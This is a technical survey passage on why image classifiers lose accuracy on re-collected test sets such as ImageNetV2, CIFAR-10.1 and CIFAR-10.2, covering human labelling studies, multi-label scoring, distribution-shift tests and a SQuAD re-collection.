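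Recht and colleagues, who created ImageNetV2, do not seem to have published a detailed reply to the statistical argument. Three of the four later co-wrote the robustness study by Taori and colleagues, which contains an indirect reply and still uses ImageNetV2 as a main example of a natural change of dataset. The study argues that an ideal classifier should do about equally well on both test sets because people had thoroughly reviewed their labels. Correct labels alone don't guarantee this, as the gap between TopImages and MatchedFrequency shows, so the argument also depends on evidence that people find the old and new images equally easy.

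A conference reviewer of the study by Taori and colleagues objected that the effects found by Engstrom's team explained "almost all" of the drop, though that team's own estimate was about 70%. Taori and colleagues responded by citing *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), in which trained people scored about the same on both test sets while every model lost accuracy. The reviewer wrote that these results had changed their view of the drop. The response does not challenge the vote correction but disputes its importance. Even if fewer annotators select the new images, a classifier as robust as a trained person would not lose accuracy on them.

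## Are the new images harder for people, or are they scored unfairly?

Trained people do almost equally well on the old and new ImageNet images, so the new ones don't seem much harder for them. The usual scoring is unfair because it accepts only one label per image, even though many images show several things, but this affects both test sets about equally. When the same reviewers decided which extra labels to accept on both sets, models still scored five to eight points lower on the new one. A second research team reports smaller drops, close to zero for some models, but its labels for the old and new images came from different people using different methods.

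### Nine students and the hardest CIFAR-10 images

Recht and colleagues looked through the CIFAR-10.1 images that most models had misclassified and found them valid and recognisable. Because they had chosen those images themselves, they also ran a small experiment with other people.

Researchers ranked the images in each test set by how many models had labelled them correctly and took roughly the hardest 5%, 500 from CIFAR-10 and 115 from CIFAR-10.1. Nine graduate students from three research groups at Berkeley then sorted these images into the ten classes. The images appeared in random order, so the students did not know which set each one came from.

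The students averaged 77.2% on the old images and 78.0% on the new ones. Four did better on the old images and five on the new ones, with individual differences of up to five points.

Recht and colleagues call this a preliminary study. With only 115 new images, the 95% confidence interval for each student's score on them is 15 to 19 points wide. Averaging over the nine students reduces this uncertainty less than it would if each had seen different images. The study could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

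It also covers only the hardest 5% of each test set. A model that labelled all of those images correctly in the old set and none in the new one would lose only five points of overall accuracy. ResNet-110 lost 8.3 points, so at least 3.3 of them must come from easier images, which the students never saw.

### How five researchers learned 1,000 classes

The same experiment is much harder on ImageNet, because a person has to know 1,000 classes, including 118 dog breeds. Shankar and colleagues spent about a year on it. Their five labellers were all among the paper's six authors. Four of the six had created ImageNetV2, so at least three of the labellers had helped create it.

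To decide which answers to accept, labellers A, B and C collected the top predictions of 72 models on 40,683 images, about half from the original validation set and half from the three ImageNetV2 test sets. Over three months, they judged 182,597 different predictions right or wrong. They could then also accept "monitor" or "coffee mug" for a picture officially labelled "desk", and accept both answers when a shore might belong to a lake or a sea.

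Multi-label accuracy is the share of images for which a model's first guess matches any accepted label. Top-5 accuracy also gives credit on many images with more than one accepted label, but it is too lenient on others. For example, ImageNet has five turtle classes, so a model could name all five for any picture of a turtle and always be marked correct.

Labellers A, B and C then avoided the images for six months to reduce the chance of remembering them. D and E, who had never seen the test images, joined for the next stage. All five trained on 3,000 other images from the original validation set, with extra exercises on groups such as terriers, insects and monkeys. They consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience and wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart. None of this training used ImageNetV2.

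In the test, each labeller classified the same 2,000 images, half of them old and half new, in mixed order. They could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. The median time was 26 seconds per image, but a few took much longer, up to 40 minutes. Afterwards, the team mixed the labellers' answers with random guesses from the models and checked which were correct. The labellers could not look up what they had answered.

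### The labellers' scores

The table shows multi-label accuracy in percent. AdvProp and FixRes were among the strongest models of the time, and FixRes was trained on a billion Instagram images. The last two columns cover only the 590 object classes, which exclude animals and other organisms. The drops were calculated from unrounded scores.

| | Old images | New images | Drop | Objects, old | Objects, new |
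|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

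All the models that Shankar and colleagues tested lost between five and eight points. Among the human participants, D and E provide the cleanest comparison because they could not have remembered any test images. They lost 0.9 and 0.7 points.

With 1,000 images per set, the margin of error on each person's drop is about 1.5 to 2.5 points. A labeller's true drop could be two or three points, but it is very unlikely to be five or more. Labeller A was less accurate than AdvProp and FixRes on the old images but more accurate than both on the new ones, so people's drops are smaller not only because they started closer to 100%.

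Disputes over dog breeds can't explain why the models' accuracy dropped, because it dropped just as much on objects, where labels are less ambiguous and the best labellers scored about 99%. People and models also got mostly different images wrong. All five labellers got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 images wrong, 19 of which showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. Only two images, both containing dogs, were in both groups.

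Labelling times weakly suggest that the new images are harder for people too. The labellers' median time was a minute or less for 756 of the old images and 714 of the new ones, a difference barely larger than expected from chance. On the images labelled this quickly, the accuracy of the three models in the table was 3.6 to 7.2 points lower on the new images than on the old ones. These drops were one to two points smaller than on the full sample.

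This result can be consistent with the votes that Engstrom's team collected, in which crowd workers selected the new images less often than the old ones. Those workers had no special training and judged 48 images at a time. They might hesitate over an unfamiliar tool, for example, that someone with a guide and enough time could identify. Shankar and colleagues showed that a well-prepared person can label the new images about as accurately as the old ones, but they leave open whether untrained people would do equally well on both sets.

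### The case against single labels

Esla Timothy Anzaku and others at Ghent University give a different explanation in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024, revised 2025). They argue that ImageNetV2 has far more images with several valid labels than the original set. A model that names the monitor in a picture labelled "desk" is marked wrong under top-1 accuracy, and this would happen more often on the new images.

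The argument depends on a relabelling of ImageNetV2 by Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*. They worked in four steps:

1. EVA-02, a model with 90% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, proposed its 20 most likely labels for each of the 10,000 images.
2. Two annotators, from a group of 14 with varying experience, looked at each image and ticked every proposed label that applied.
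3. If both had ticked exactly the same labels, including the official one, the image was finished. This left 6,425 images.
4. Five more experienced annotators revised the remaining images, with one annotator per image.

They found at least two valid labels for 47.9% of the images, exactly one for 50.8%, and none for the other 1.3%.

For the original images, the Ghent team used the existing ReaL labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). That paper had also criticised single labels because correct descriptions were marked wrong. Only about 16% of the original images have more than one ReaL label. If the two figures are comparable, multi-label images are three times as common in the new set.

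The team then scored 315 models in three ways, including ordinary top-1 accuracy and ReaL accuracy. Under ReaL accuracy, which is another name for multi-label accuracy, a model's first guess counts as correct if it matches any valid label.

The third way, variable top-k scoring, tests whether a model can find all the valid labels. If an image has k valid labels, the model's k highest-ranked classes count as its answer. For a picture of a desk, a monitor and a mug, the score depends on how well the model's top three classes match those three labels. To calculate average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA), the team averages the scores separately for images with one label, two labels and so on, then averages the group results.

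| Score | Drop on ImageNetV2 (points) | Models losing less than one point |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 6 to 14 | 0 |
| ReaL accuracy | 0 to 11 | 78 |
| ASMA | 0 to 6 | 4 |

The four models in the last row are all versions of VOLO, a design trained with separate labels for different patches of an image. This may help the models recognize more than one object.

The paper's results do not support its conclusion that models on average do "equally well or even better" on ImageNetV2. Under ASMA, 311 of the 315 models still lose at least a point. Models also tend to have lower variable top-k scores on new images than on old images with the same number of labels, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, as the paper acknowledges in its discussion.

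### Does naming k labels make the test easier?

Top-5 accuracy is easier than top-1 accuracy because only one of the five guesses has to be right. Variable top-k scoring gives a model as many guesses as the image has correct labels, and wrong guesses lower its score. This is the same as top-1 accuracy for an image with one label, but stricter than ReaL accuracy for an image with several, because ReaL gives full marks for naming any one of them.

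The scoring rule gives the model some advantage by providing the number of labels to predict. A real system for listing objects would have to determine that number itself. The team says it intends the method only for diagnosis.

The method also assumes that a model trained to give one label will rank the other objects in a picture highly. To test this, the team cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted two to nine at a time onto a black background, so that models could not use the surroundings to identify them. Models still found many of the objects, though they did worse than on natural images.

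ASMA is harder to interpret than the guessing rule because it gives every group of images the same weight, even though the ReaL labels put 39,394 of the original images in the one-label group and only 161 in the five-label group. Equal weighting is useful here because it stops differences in the mix of images from affecting the score. But it also means that a six-point drop in ASMA does not correspond to six more errors per 100 images, so we can't compare it directly with the five to eight points that Shankar and colleagues found.

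The published formula also seems to contain a mistake. It counts as correct every class on which the model's answer and the label list agree, including the hundreds of classes that appear in neither. With 1,000 classes, a model that gets a single-label image wrong would still score 99.8% on it. The ten best models reportedly score only 67% to 75% on the pasted objects, so the team must have calculated something stricter. The team may have divided the number of labels that appear in both the model's answer and the label list by the number that appear in either.

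### How many images have several labels?

How many labels annotators find depends heavily on how they look. The table gives the share of images that each relabelling project found to have more than one valid label. Most projects covered only part of the test set.

| Source of labels | Original images | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 16% | – |
| Shankar and colleagues, first review | 18.2% | – |
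| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 21.6% | – |
| Shankar and colleagues, samples of 1,000 | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* | 33.3% | – |
| Anzaku and colleagues | – | 47.9% |

The estimates for the original images alone range from 16% to 33%. The highest comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which attributes it to a more exhaustive search for labels. Shankar and colleagues' estimate rose from 18% to 30%, presumably because they added labels to 531 of the 2,000 test images in their second review.

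ReaL's annotators chose from about eight proposed labels per image, while those who relabelled ImageNetV2 had 20. Annotators also saw 20 model predictions per image in the relabelling of 625 ImageNet classes described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which reports that this prevented many omissions but risked some bias. Much of the difference between 16% and 48% could therefore come from the method. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption* accepts that some of the variation between estimates may come from the methods, but treats the difference between the two sets as real.

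Only the estimates of 30.0% and 34.4% come from the same people using the same method on both sets. They differ by 4.4 points, with a margin of error of about 4.1, so the true difference could be from almost zero to 8.5 points.

### Why the remaining drops differ

| | Shankar and colleagues | *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption* |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | One guess that matches any accepted label | ReaL: the same. ASMA: k guesses, compared with the full list |
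| Labels for the two sets | Same reviewers and method | Different annotators and methods |
| Where possible labels came from | Guesses by 72 models, then the labellers' own answers | Old set: several models. New set: EVA-02 alone |
| Models tested | Models up to 2020 | 315 models, including the 100 most accurate in a large public collection |
| Remaining drop | 5 to 8 points | 0 to 11 points (ReaL), 0 to 6 points (ASMA) |

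Each additional valid label adds an answer that counts as correct. If the annotators searched the new images more thoroughly than the old ones, ReaL accuracy would rise more on the new set and the drop would shrink, even if the two sets had identical contents. The drop could shrink further if annotators accepted some doubtful labels because EVA-02 had suggested them. Models that make similar guesses would then score higher, and the 315 models include relatives of EVA-02.

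Another difference may instead make the drop look larger. ReaL has no labels for 3,163 of the original images, about 6%, compared with 1.3% of the new ones. If the unlabeled images are mostly hard, leaving them out raises the scores on the old set.

Newer models also lose less accuracy before the scoring is changed. Some of the 315 models lost only six points in top-1 accuracy, so a fairer scoring rule had a smaller drop to reduce. The lower end of the range in the Ghent results is therefore a poor guide to how a 2019 model would have done.

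The Ghent team also objects that Shankar and colleagues did not specify which of the three ImageNetV2 sets their test images came from. This matters because models do much better on two of the sets than on the third, MatchedFrequency. Most of the images probably came from MatchedFrequency, because an equal mix of the three would have lowered top-1 accuracy by only about four points on average, and ResNet-50 lost 8.4 points even with multi-label scoring.

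### How much could four more points explain?

A short calculation shows how much the extra multi-label images could matter. Let a be a model's top-1 accuracy on single-label images, and suppose that it is d points lower on multi-label images. If these make up a share q of the test set, then:

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × a + q × (a − d) = a − q × d

If only the share of multi-label images changes between the two sets, the accuracy drop is the change in that share multiplied by the accuracy gap between single-label and multi-label images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that models' top-1 accuracy is about 10 points lower on images with several objects, but that this gap almost vanishes when the label of any object in the image counts as correct.

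If models are 10 points less accurate on multi-label images (d = 10), a 4.4-point rise in the share of those images lowers accuracy by 0.044 × 10 = 0.44 points. That is less than a twentieth of the average 11.8-point drop in top-1 accuracy on MatchedFrequency. Even a rise from 16% to 48% would account for only 0.32 × 10 = 3.2 points. For a 4.4-point rise to explain the whole drop, models would have to be 268 points less accurate on multi-label images, which is impossible.

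Yet multi-label scoring reduces the drop by much more than 0.44 points. The table shows why by comparing ResNet-50's error rates under the two rules. The model's top-1 accuracy is 76.0% on the original validation set, and the 2019 line predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2. The comparison is rough because the multi-label figures come from samples of 1,000 images.

| | Old images | New images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
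| Errors with one accepted label | 24.0% | 35.8% | 11.8 points |
| Errors with several accepted labels | 15.8% | 24.3% | 8.5 points |
| Share of errors forgiven | 34% | 32% | |

On both sets, about a third of ResNet-50's apparent errors were valid answers. Counting these answers as correct removes about a third of the errors from each set, and so about a third of the accuracy drop between them, even if the new set has no more multi-label images than the old one.

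In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern with a much stronger model, Google's ViT-3B, which has 89.5% top-1 accuracy. They used the labels that Shankar and colleagues had accepted, but those labels were incomplete because a new model can give a correct answer that no earlier model gave. The title refers to a picture of unbaked dough that the model called a bagel.

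A panel of five people reviewed all 676 of the model's apparent errors on the original images. In 44% of them, the model's answer was correct or unclear, or the official label was faulty. The same was true of 47% of a sample of 100 apparent errors on ImageNetV2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So even multi-label scoring underestimates new models unless someone reviews their answers, but it seems to do so about equally on both sets.

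After this review, ViT-3B reached 97.8% on the original images that the five people labelled, slightly above the best labeller's 97.4%. Vasudevan and colleagues also tested the model Greedy Soups, which scored 98.6%. Trained people no longer have a clear lead on the old images, although the best labeller was slightly ahead of both models on objects.

The contrast between people and the models that Shankar and colleagues tested is especially clear in the relative increase in errors. ResNet-50 made about 1.5 times as many errors on the new images as on the old ones, whether the scoring accepted one label per image or several. With multi-label scoring, FixRes made 2.3 times as many. The five labellers together made only 1.1 times as many.

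## Can the difference between the old and new images be found and described?

Statistical tests can detect a difference between the old and new CIFAR-10 images, but researchers have described it only in part. The difference is hard to find because even a small one can lower a model's accuracy by many points. Accuracy could drop eight points even if no method could correctly identify an image as old or new more than about 54% of the time.

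### Three checks on CIFAR-10.1

Recht and colleagues first looked for the difference by training a discriminator, a neural network that predicts which of the two test sets an image came from. If both sets came from the same population, it could do no better than chance. They trained it on 1,600 images from each set and tested it on another 400 from each. They trained some networks from scratch and started others from models already trained to classify CIFAR-10.

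The table gives the share of correct guesses in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Discriminator | From scratch | Already trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 50.1 (46.6 to 53.6) | 52.9 (49.4 to 56.4) |
| ResNet-110 | 50.3 (46.7 to 53.8) | 53.1 (49.6 to 56.6) |

All four intervals include 50%, so the networks may have learned nothing useful.

The second check was whether training a model on some of the new images would improve its accuracy on the rest, as it should if the new images differed from the old ones in a consistent way. Recht and colleagues added 1,010 images from CIFAR-10.1 to the normal training set, retrained a VGG network and tested it on the remaining 1,011. They did this twice, with different random halves. Accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images.

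In their 2018 paper, Recht and colleagues took this as further evidence against a large shift between the two sets. The 2019 paper adds another possibility, that the network was unable to learn the new distribution. The network had little chance to learn it, since the new images made up only 2% of its training data. The test also used only 1,011 images, which gives a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. The experiment shows that a thousand examples are not enough to recover the eight missing points, but a gain of one or two could have gone undetected.

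The third check measured the effect of the shortage of ships in CIFAR-10.1. On the exactly balanced version, the weaker models gained about 0.3 points and the best model's drop stayed the same. A large effect was unlikely, because raising the share of ships from 8% to 10% changes a model's accuracy by 0.02 times the difference between its accuracy on ships and on everything else. A model that was 15 points better on ships would gain 0.3 points.

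### How a small difference can cost eight points

The discriminator's failure is compatible with the size of the drop, which can be shown using the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two populations are. Any set of labelled images, such as all those showing a red truck, makes up some share of the old population D and some share of the new population D′. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between these two shares across all such sets. It is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. It is also the smallest fraction of the old population that one would have to replace to turn it into the new one.

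The argument has four steps:

1. Fix a classifier and let R be the set of all labelled images that it gets right. Its accuracy on the old population is the share of D that lies in R, written D(R). On the new population it is D′(R).
2. R is one of the sets that the definition of TV allows, so the classifier's drop, D(R) − D′(R), can't be larger than TV.
3. Now give a discriminator equal numbers of old and new examples, and let B be the set of those it calls "old". It is right on a share D(B) of the old examples and 1 − D′(B) of the new ones. Its accuracy is the average of the two, ½ + ½ × (D(B) − D′(B)).
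4. The best discriminator chooses B to make that difference as large as possible, which by definition is TV. Its accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2.

ResNet-110 lost 8.3 points on CIFAR-10.1, so the total variation distance between the old and new image distributions must be at least 0.083. The best possible discriminator must therefore score at least (1 + 0.083)/2, or about 54.2%. That score is within the error bars of both networks that had already trained on CIFAR-10.

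ResNet-110 can itself serve as such a discriminator, with the examples it classifies correctly counted as "old" and those it misclassifies counted as "new". This rule is right on 93.5% of the old examples and 14.8% of the new ones, an average of 54.2%.

A model from the 2018 paper makes the arithmetic easier to picture. Recht and colleagues imagined that both test sets contain the same two kinds of image, easy and hard, in different proportions. Suppose that ResNet-110 gets 2.35% of the easy images wrong and 85.35% of the hard ones. If hard images make up 5% of the old set and 15% of the new one, its error rates are 6.5% and 14.8%, which are the measured values. Only one image in ten has changed from easy to hard, and even a perfect discriminator would score just 55%. Someone comparing ten old images with ten new ones could expect to find one extra hard image among the new ones. (Recht and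 colleagues offered the model as an illustration, and these numbers are only one way of making it fit.)

The experiment was also too small to detect such a weak signal reliably. With 800 test images, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a discriminator with a true accuracy of 54.2% would score clearly above chance in only about two out of three such experiments.

The calculation treats the whole 8.3 points as a distribution gap. If overfitting or chance caused part of it, the required distance would be smaller. The calculation also gives only a minimum distance. If every new image had a faint mark in one corner, a discriminator could score 100% while other models lost no accuracy. Finally, a network trained on 3,200 images may fall far short of the best possible discriminator.

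The least obvious assumption is that the same picture would get the same label in both sets. The bound applies to images together with their labels, but the networks in the experiment were given only the images. Without this assumption, an image-only discriminator is not guaranteed to be able to reach 54.2%. If the new annotators had labelled some pictures differently, models could lose accuracy even if the new pictures were indistinguishable from the old ones.

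A larger drop in accuracy implies a larger distance between the old and new data. The weakest random-features model in the 2018 paper fell from 83.3% to 67.9%, so a discriminator with access to labels could score at least 57.7%. This is slightly above the top of the networks' error bars, although sampling error in the drop makes the comparison uncertain. The networks therefore probably missed part of the difference, unless that part was in the labels.

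### Tests that do tell the two sets apart

More sensitive tests found a difference in the images alone. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1 using a kernel, a function that gives every pair of images a similarity score. Their test statistic is an estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD²:

MMD² = average similarity of two old images + average similarity of two new images − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new image

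If both sets come from the same population, the three averages should be about equal and the statistic close to zero. To see how large the statistic could get by chance, the team pooled all the images, split them at random into two groups and recalculated it, many times. The sets count as different if the real value is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

The result depends heavily on what the kernel treats as similar. A simple kernel compares all images pixel by pixel in the same way, and can miss differences that affect only some kinds of picture. Liu and colleagues measured similarity partly on features from a neural network, which they trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible relative to its random variation. They trained it on 1,000 images from each set, then ran the test on the remaining new images, just over a thousand, and an equal number of old ones. Testing on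 separate images matters because a kernel tuned to the test images would find differences that were only noise.

The table shows how often each method reported a difference, averaged over ten repetitions. If there were no difference, each method should still report one about 5% of the time.

| Test | Difference detected |
|---|---|
| Kernel based on a neural network | 74.4% |
| Average similarity to a set of chosen points | 58.8% |
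| Discriminator, using its confidence scores | 52.9% |
| Discriminator, counting correct guesses | 45.2% |
| Simple Gaussian kernel | 31.6% |
| Comparison of smoothed frequencies | 17.1% |

All six tests detected a difference more often than expected by chance, so the two sets of images almost certainly come from different populations. But even the best test, trained on half of CIFAR-10.1 and applied to the other half, missed the difference about a quarter of the time.

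The fourth method is essentially the one Recht and colleagues tried without success, but the two results are compatible. A detection rate of 45% with roughly 2,000 test images is consistent with a discriminator that is right about 51.7% of the time. With 800 test images, the same discriminator would have detected a difference in about one experiment in four.

Liu and colleagues point out that if a model does not depend on the old test set, its drop in accuracy already shows that the old and new labelled images differ in some way. Their own test shows that the difference is at least partly in the images themselves. It can't establish that this difference causes the errors, because it could also detect a slight change in colour that affects no classifier. The paper suggests that the learned kernel helps somewhat in interpreting the difference, and it leaves ImageNetV2, which Liu and colleagues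 considered more challenging, for future work.

CIFAR-10.1 has since been used to test methods designed to work with few images. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) first trains the kernel on easier comparisons, such as telling two CIFAR-100 classes apart, and then applies it to the old and new images.

### CIFAR-10.2: harder or different?

A model may be less accurate on new images because they are harder, so that any model would do worse on them, or because they differ from the images it trained on. If they are only different, a model trained on the new kind would have similar trouble with the old kind. CIFAR-10.1 is far too small to train a good classifier on, so it can't be used to test which explanation is right.

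A second re-collection made the comparison possible. In *CIFAR 10.2*, Lu, Nott and colleagues released 12,000 more images from Tiny Images, 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, which they had prepared for their 2020 paper *Harder or Different?*. They again followed the CIFAR-10 procedure closely, but with different annotators from those of CIFAR-10.1. The release includes each image's search keyword and position in Tiny Images, so anyone can trace an image to its source.

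One can train the same kind of network separately on old and new images, then test both networks on each test set. If the new images are different but no harder, each network should do better on the test set that matches its training. If they are harder but otherwise similar, both networks should do worse on the new test set. For a fair comparison, the two training sets should be the same size, which means using only a fifth of the old one.

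Using a different method, Miller and colleagues also concluded that the new images are both harder and different. They took models trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR, enlarged the CIFAR images, and restricted the models' answers to the ImageNet classes that correspond to CIFAR's. These models could not have learned patterns specific to the old CIFAR-10 images, so if they are less accurate on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, the new images must be harder for them.

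These models also lost accuracy, but less than models trained on CIFAR-10. On a plot of new accuracy against old, they lie on a separate line between the one for CIFAR-10-trained models and the line of equal accuracy. Miller and colleagues conclude that part of the usual drop occurs because training on CIFAR-10 biases a model towards patterns that are more useful on the old test set than on the new one, and that the rest occurs because the new images are harder.

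The split between the two parts depends on the model, however. Miller and colleagues also tested two CLIP models, which had no CIFAR-10 training either. The CLIP models lay only slightly above the ordinary line and below the ImageNet models. Even among models without CIFAR-10 training, then, the same images are evidently not equally hard. If difficulty were a fixed property of the images, the CLIP and ImageNet models should have dropped by about the same amount at a given accuracy.

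Further training on CIFAR-10 raised the ImageNet models' accuracy on both the old and new images. But it also moved them back to the usual line relating the two accuracies, so they lost the advantage they had shown on the new images. Training linear classifiers on ImageNet had a similar effect on PE-core G and SigLIP 2.

The harder part could simply be a result of CIFAR-10.2's size. It is six times as large as CIFAR-10.1, so its annotators may have had to go further into the pictures that the original students had not used.

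### Are some of the new labels wrong?

Labelling errors may account for some of the apparent difficulty. *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023), which presents a tool for inspecting individual artificial neurons, compares how a ResNet-18 responds to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. It describes the network's roughly ten-point loss of accuracy as very hard to explain because the two sets look so similar.

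One study looked for two kinds of difference between the old and new images. The first was new features, meaning that neurons respond less strongly to the new images because familiar patterns are missing. To measure this, the study compared each neuron's highest average response to any class between the two sets. The second was spurious features, such as a colour that goes with one class in the old images and another class in the new ones. To measure this, the study checked whether the ten classes, ordered by how strongly each neuron responded to them, came in the same order on both sets. It found little of either. For example, one neuron responded to dogs in both sets, and another responded to planes in both. ImageNetV2 also had low scores on both measures.

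Sarkar and colleagues then examined images that the network had confused, such as planes it classified as dogs and vice versa. They saw many mislabelled and difficult images among those from CIFAR-10.2, more than among those from CIFAR-10, and attributed the drop to such images.

This is weak evidence for so large an effect, because it includes no count of the errors and shows only one pair of classes. Looking at a model's mistakes is also a good way to find wrong labels in any dataset, since a correct answer counts as a mistake when the label is wrong. For labelling errors alone to lower accuracy by ten points, about one new image in ten would need a wrong label, on top of the share already mislabelled in the old set.

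CIFAR-10.1 can't contain that many wrong labels. The best model's predictions match 95.5% of its labels, so at most about 4.5% can be wrong, unless some of the model's errors match the annotators'. Recht and colleagues also checked the hardest images in the set and found their labels correct. Neither point applies to CIFAR-10.2, which had different annotators.

A modest number of wrong labels would still matter when deciding whether the images are harder or different. Every model loses accuracy on mislabelled pictures, whatever it was trained on, so these pictures would count as harder in Miller and colleagues' experiment. A test that compares only the pictures would not detect the wrong labels.

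### An ImageNet chosen by caption

Ali Shirali and Moritz Hardt looked for the difference in how people select images. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023), they built another version of ImageNet from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and chose the images for each class from the captions alone. They wanted to know what ImageNet would have been like if its makers had selected images in another reasonable way, and did not intend to repeat the original procedure faithfully.

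Models trained on ImageNet did considerably worse on Shirali and Hardt's LAIONet. Images within each class also varied much more in LAIONet than in ImageNet.

They traced this to whether the person or program selecting the images had access to the images themselves. ImageNet's annotators looked at each picture before accepting it, so they could favour pictures that showed the class in a typical way, such as a live shark in blue water rather than a fin in the distance. A caption conveys only a little of what is in a picture. Two photographs captioned "great white shark" are equally likely to be selected, however unusual one of them looks, so choosing by caption preserves more of the natural variety.

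LAIONet selects images by caption, and a caption may mention something that the picture hardly shows, so some of the lost accuracy could come from less reliable labels. ImageNetV2 does not have this problem, but it also lacks LAIONet's clean contrast with ImageNet, because the annotators of both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 saw the pictures. Any difference between their selections must therefore be one of degree. The original annotators may have insisted more on typical pictures, which would fit the large effect of selection frequency on accuracy. This explanation describes only how people chose the images and leaves open which visible features made a picture typical.

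### Object size, pose and filters

Recht and colleagues proposed three such features for future study: object size, unusual poses, and filters such as sepia or black and white. They did not measure how common any of these were in the two ImageNet test sets. Their review had already removed some extreme cases.

To show that a feature explains part of the drop, researchers would need to count how often it occurs in both sets and measure how much accuracy models lose when it is present. As with multi-label images, the change in the feature's share multiplied by that loss gives the part of the drop it explains. Suppose that models are 20 points less accurate on sepia photographs. For sepia alone to explain even the 3.6 points that Engstrom and colleagues could not attribute to selection frequency, its share would have to be 18 percentage points higher in the new set. Recht and colleagues would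 probably have noticed such an increase when they compared the old and new images of each class. Several less conspicuous features could together produce the same drop, and each would be harder to find.

People also have to think of a feature before they can count it. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) automates this step. A program captions the images, a language model uses the captions to suggest how the two sets differ, and another model checks which suggestions fit the images. The paper applies this method to ImageNet and ImageNetV2, among other pairs. The method can list candidate differences, but a feature that is more common in the new images can explain the accuracy drop only if models also do worse on images that have it.

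Most direct tests of single features change pictures artificially, as *CNS-Bench* does. Because everything else stays the same, these tests can show that a change lowers accuracy, but they don't measure how often that change occurs in a re-collected set. Friedman and Chowers (2024) used generated images to vary the strength of a shift and found that accuracy fell even when people could barely see the change. If the new photographs differ from the old ones in similarly faint ways, researchers are unlikely to find the cause of the accuracy drop by looking at them.

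## What happened when other benchmarks were re-collected?

The results vary far more than for images. On new questions about Wikipedia articles, reading-comprehension models lost about 1.5 points on average. Some systems that find names in news reports did slightly better on articles from 2020 than on the 1996 articles in the original test. On school mathematics, some language models lost up to eight points, while others with the same original score lost almost none. A coding agent lost 24 points on new software problems, probably for several reasons.

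For language models, accuracy drops can also come from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Contamination mattered little for the 2019 image classifiers, most of which learned from a fixed set of images that anyone could compare with the test set. Language models learn from a large part of the public web, where people also publish benchmarks.

### SQuAD: new questions about old and new kinds of text

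SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading comprehension. Each item has a passage, a question, and an answer taken word for word from the passage. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with a reference answer.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built four new test sets for SQuAD. Recht and Schmidt, two of ImageNetV2's creators, were co-authors. This time the team had the original code, provided by SQuAD's creators. For the test set closest to the original, they drew 48 articles at random from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, leaving out any already used in SQuAD's public data. They used the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD appeared, and matched the original passage lengths. Their Mechanical Turk workers had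 the original interface, instructions and time limits, and the same pay, adjusted for inflation.

SQuAD's written description gives a minimum passage length of 500 characters, but the dataset also contains shorter passages because its creators adopted that rule midway through the work.

The platform used to recruit workers for the original SQuAD no longer existed when the dataset was re-collected, and the new workers could write questions for at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

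For the other three test sets, the team kept the procedure but took the passages from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts or Amazon product reviews. They then reran more than 100 models exactly as submitted. Some of the authors also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 others.

| Source of passages | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | Slope of new score against old |
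|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. The Wikipedia slope of 0.92 is consistent with some overfitting, since the best model, XLNet, lost 2.7 points while a model 18 points weaker lost only 0.7. But humans started from the same score as XLNet, 95.1, and also lost 2.7 points, which overfitting to the old questions can't explain. Perhaps the new reference answers are a little less consistent, which would lower the highest scores the most.

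Rankings on the new Wikipedia set barely changed near the top, though one mid-ranked model fell from 62nd to 71st place. On the Amazon reviews, XLNet fell from first to fifth. It also lost nearly 10 points on the *New York Times* set, far more than models with similar original scores, and the team could not trace the drop to a difference in punctuation characters.

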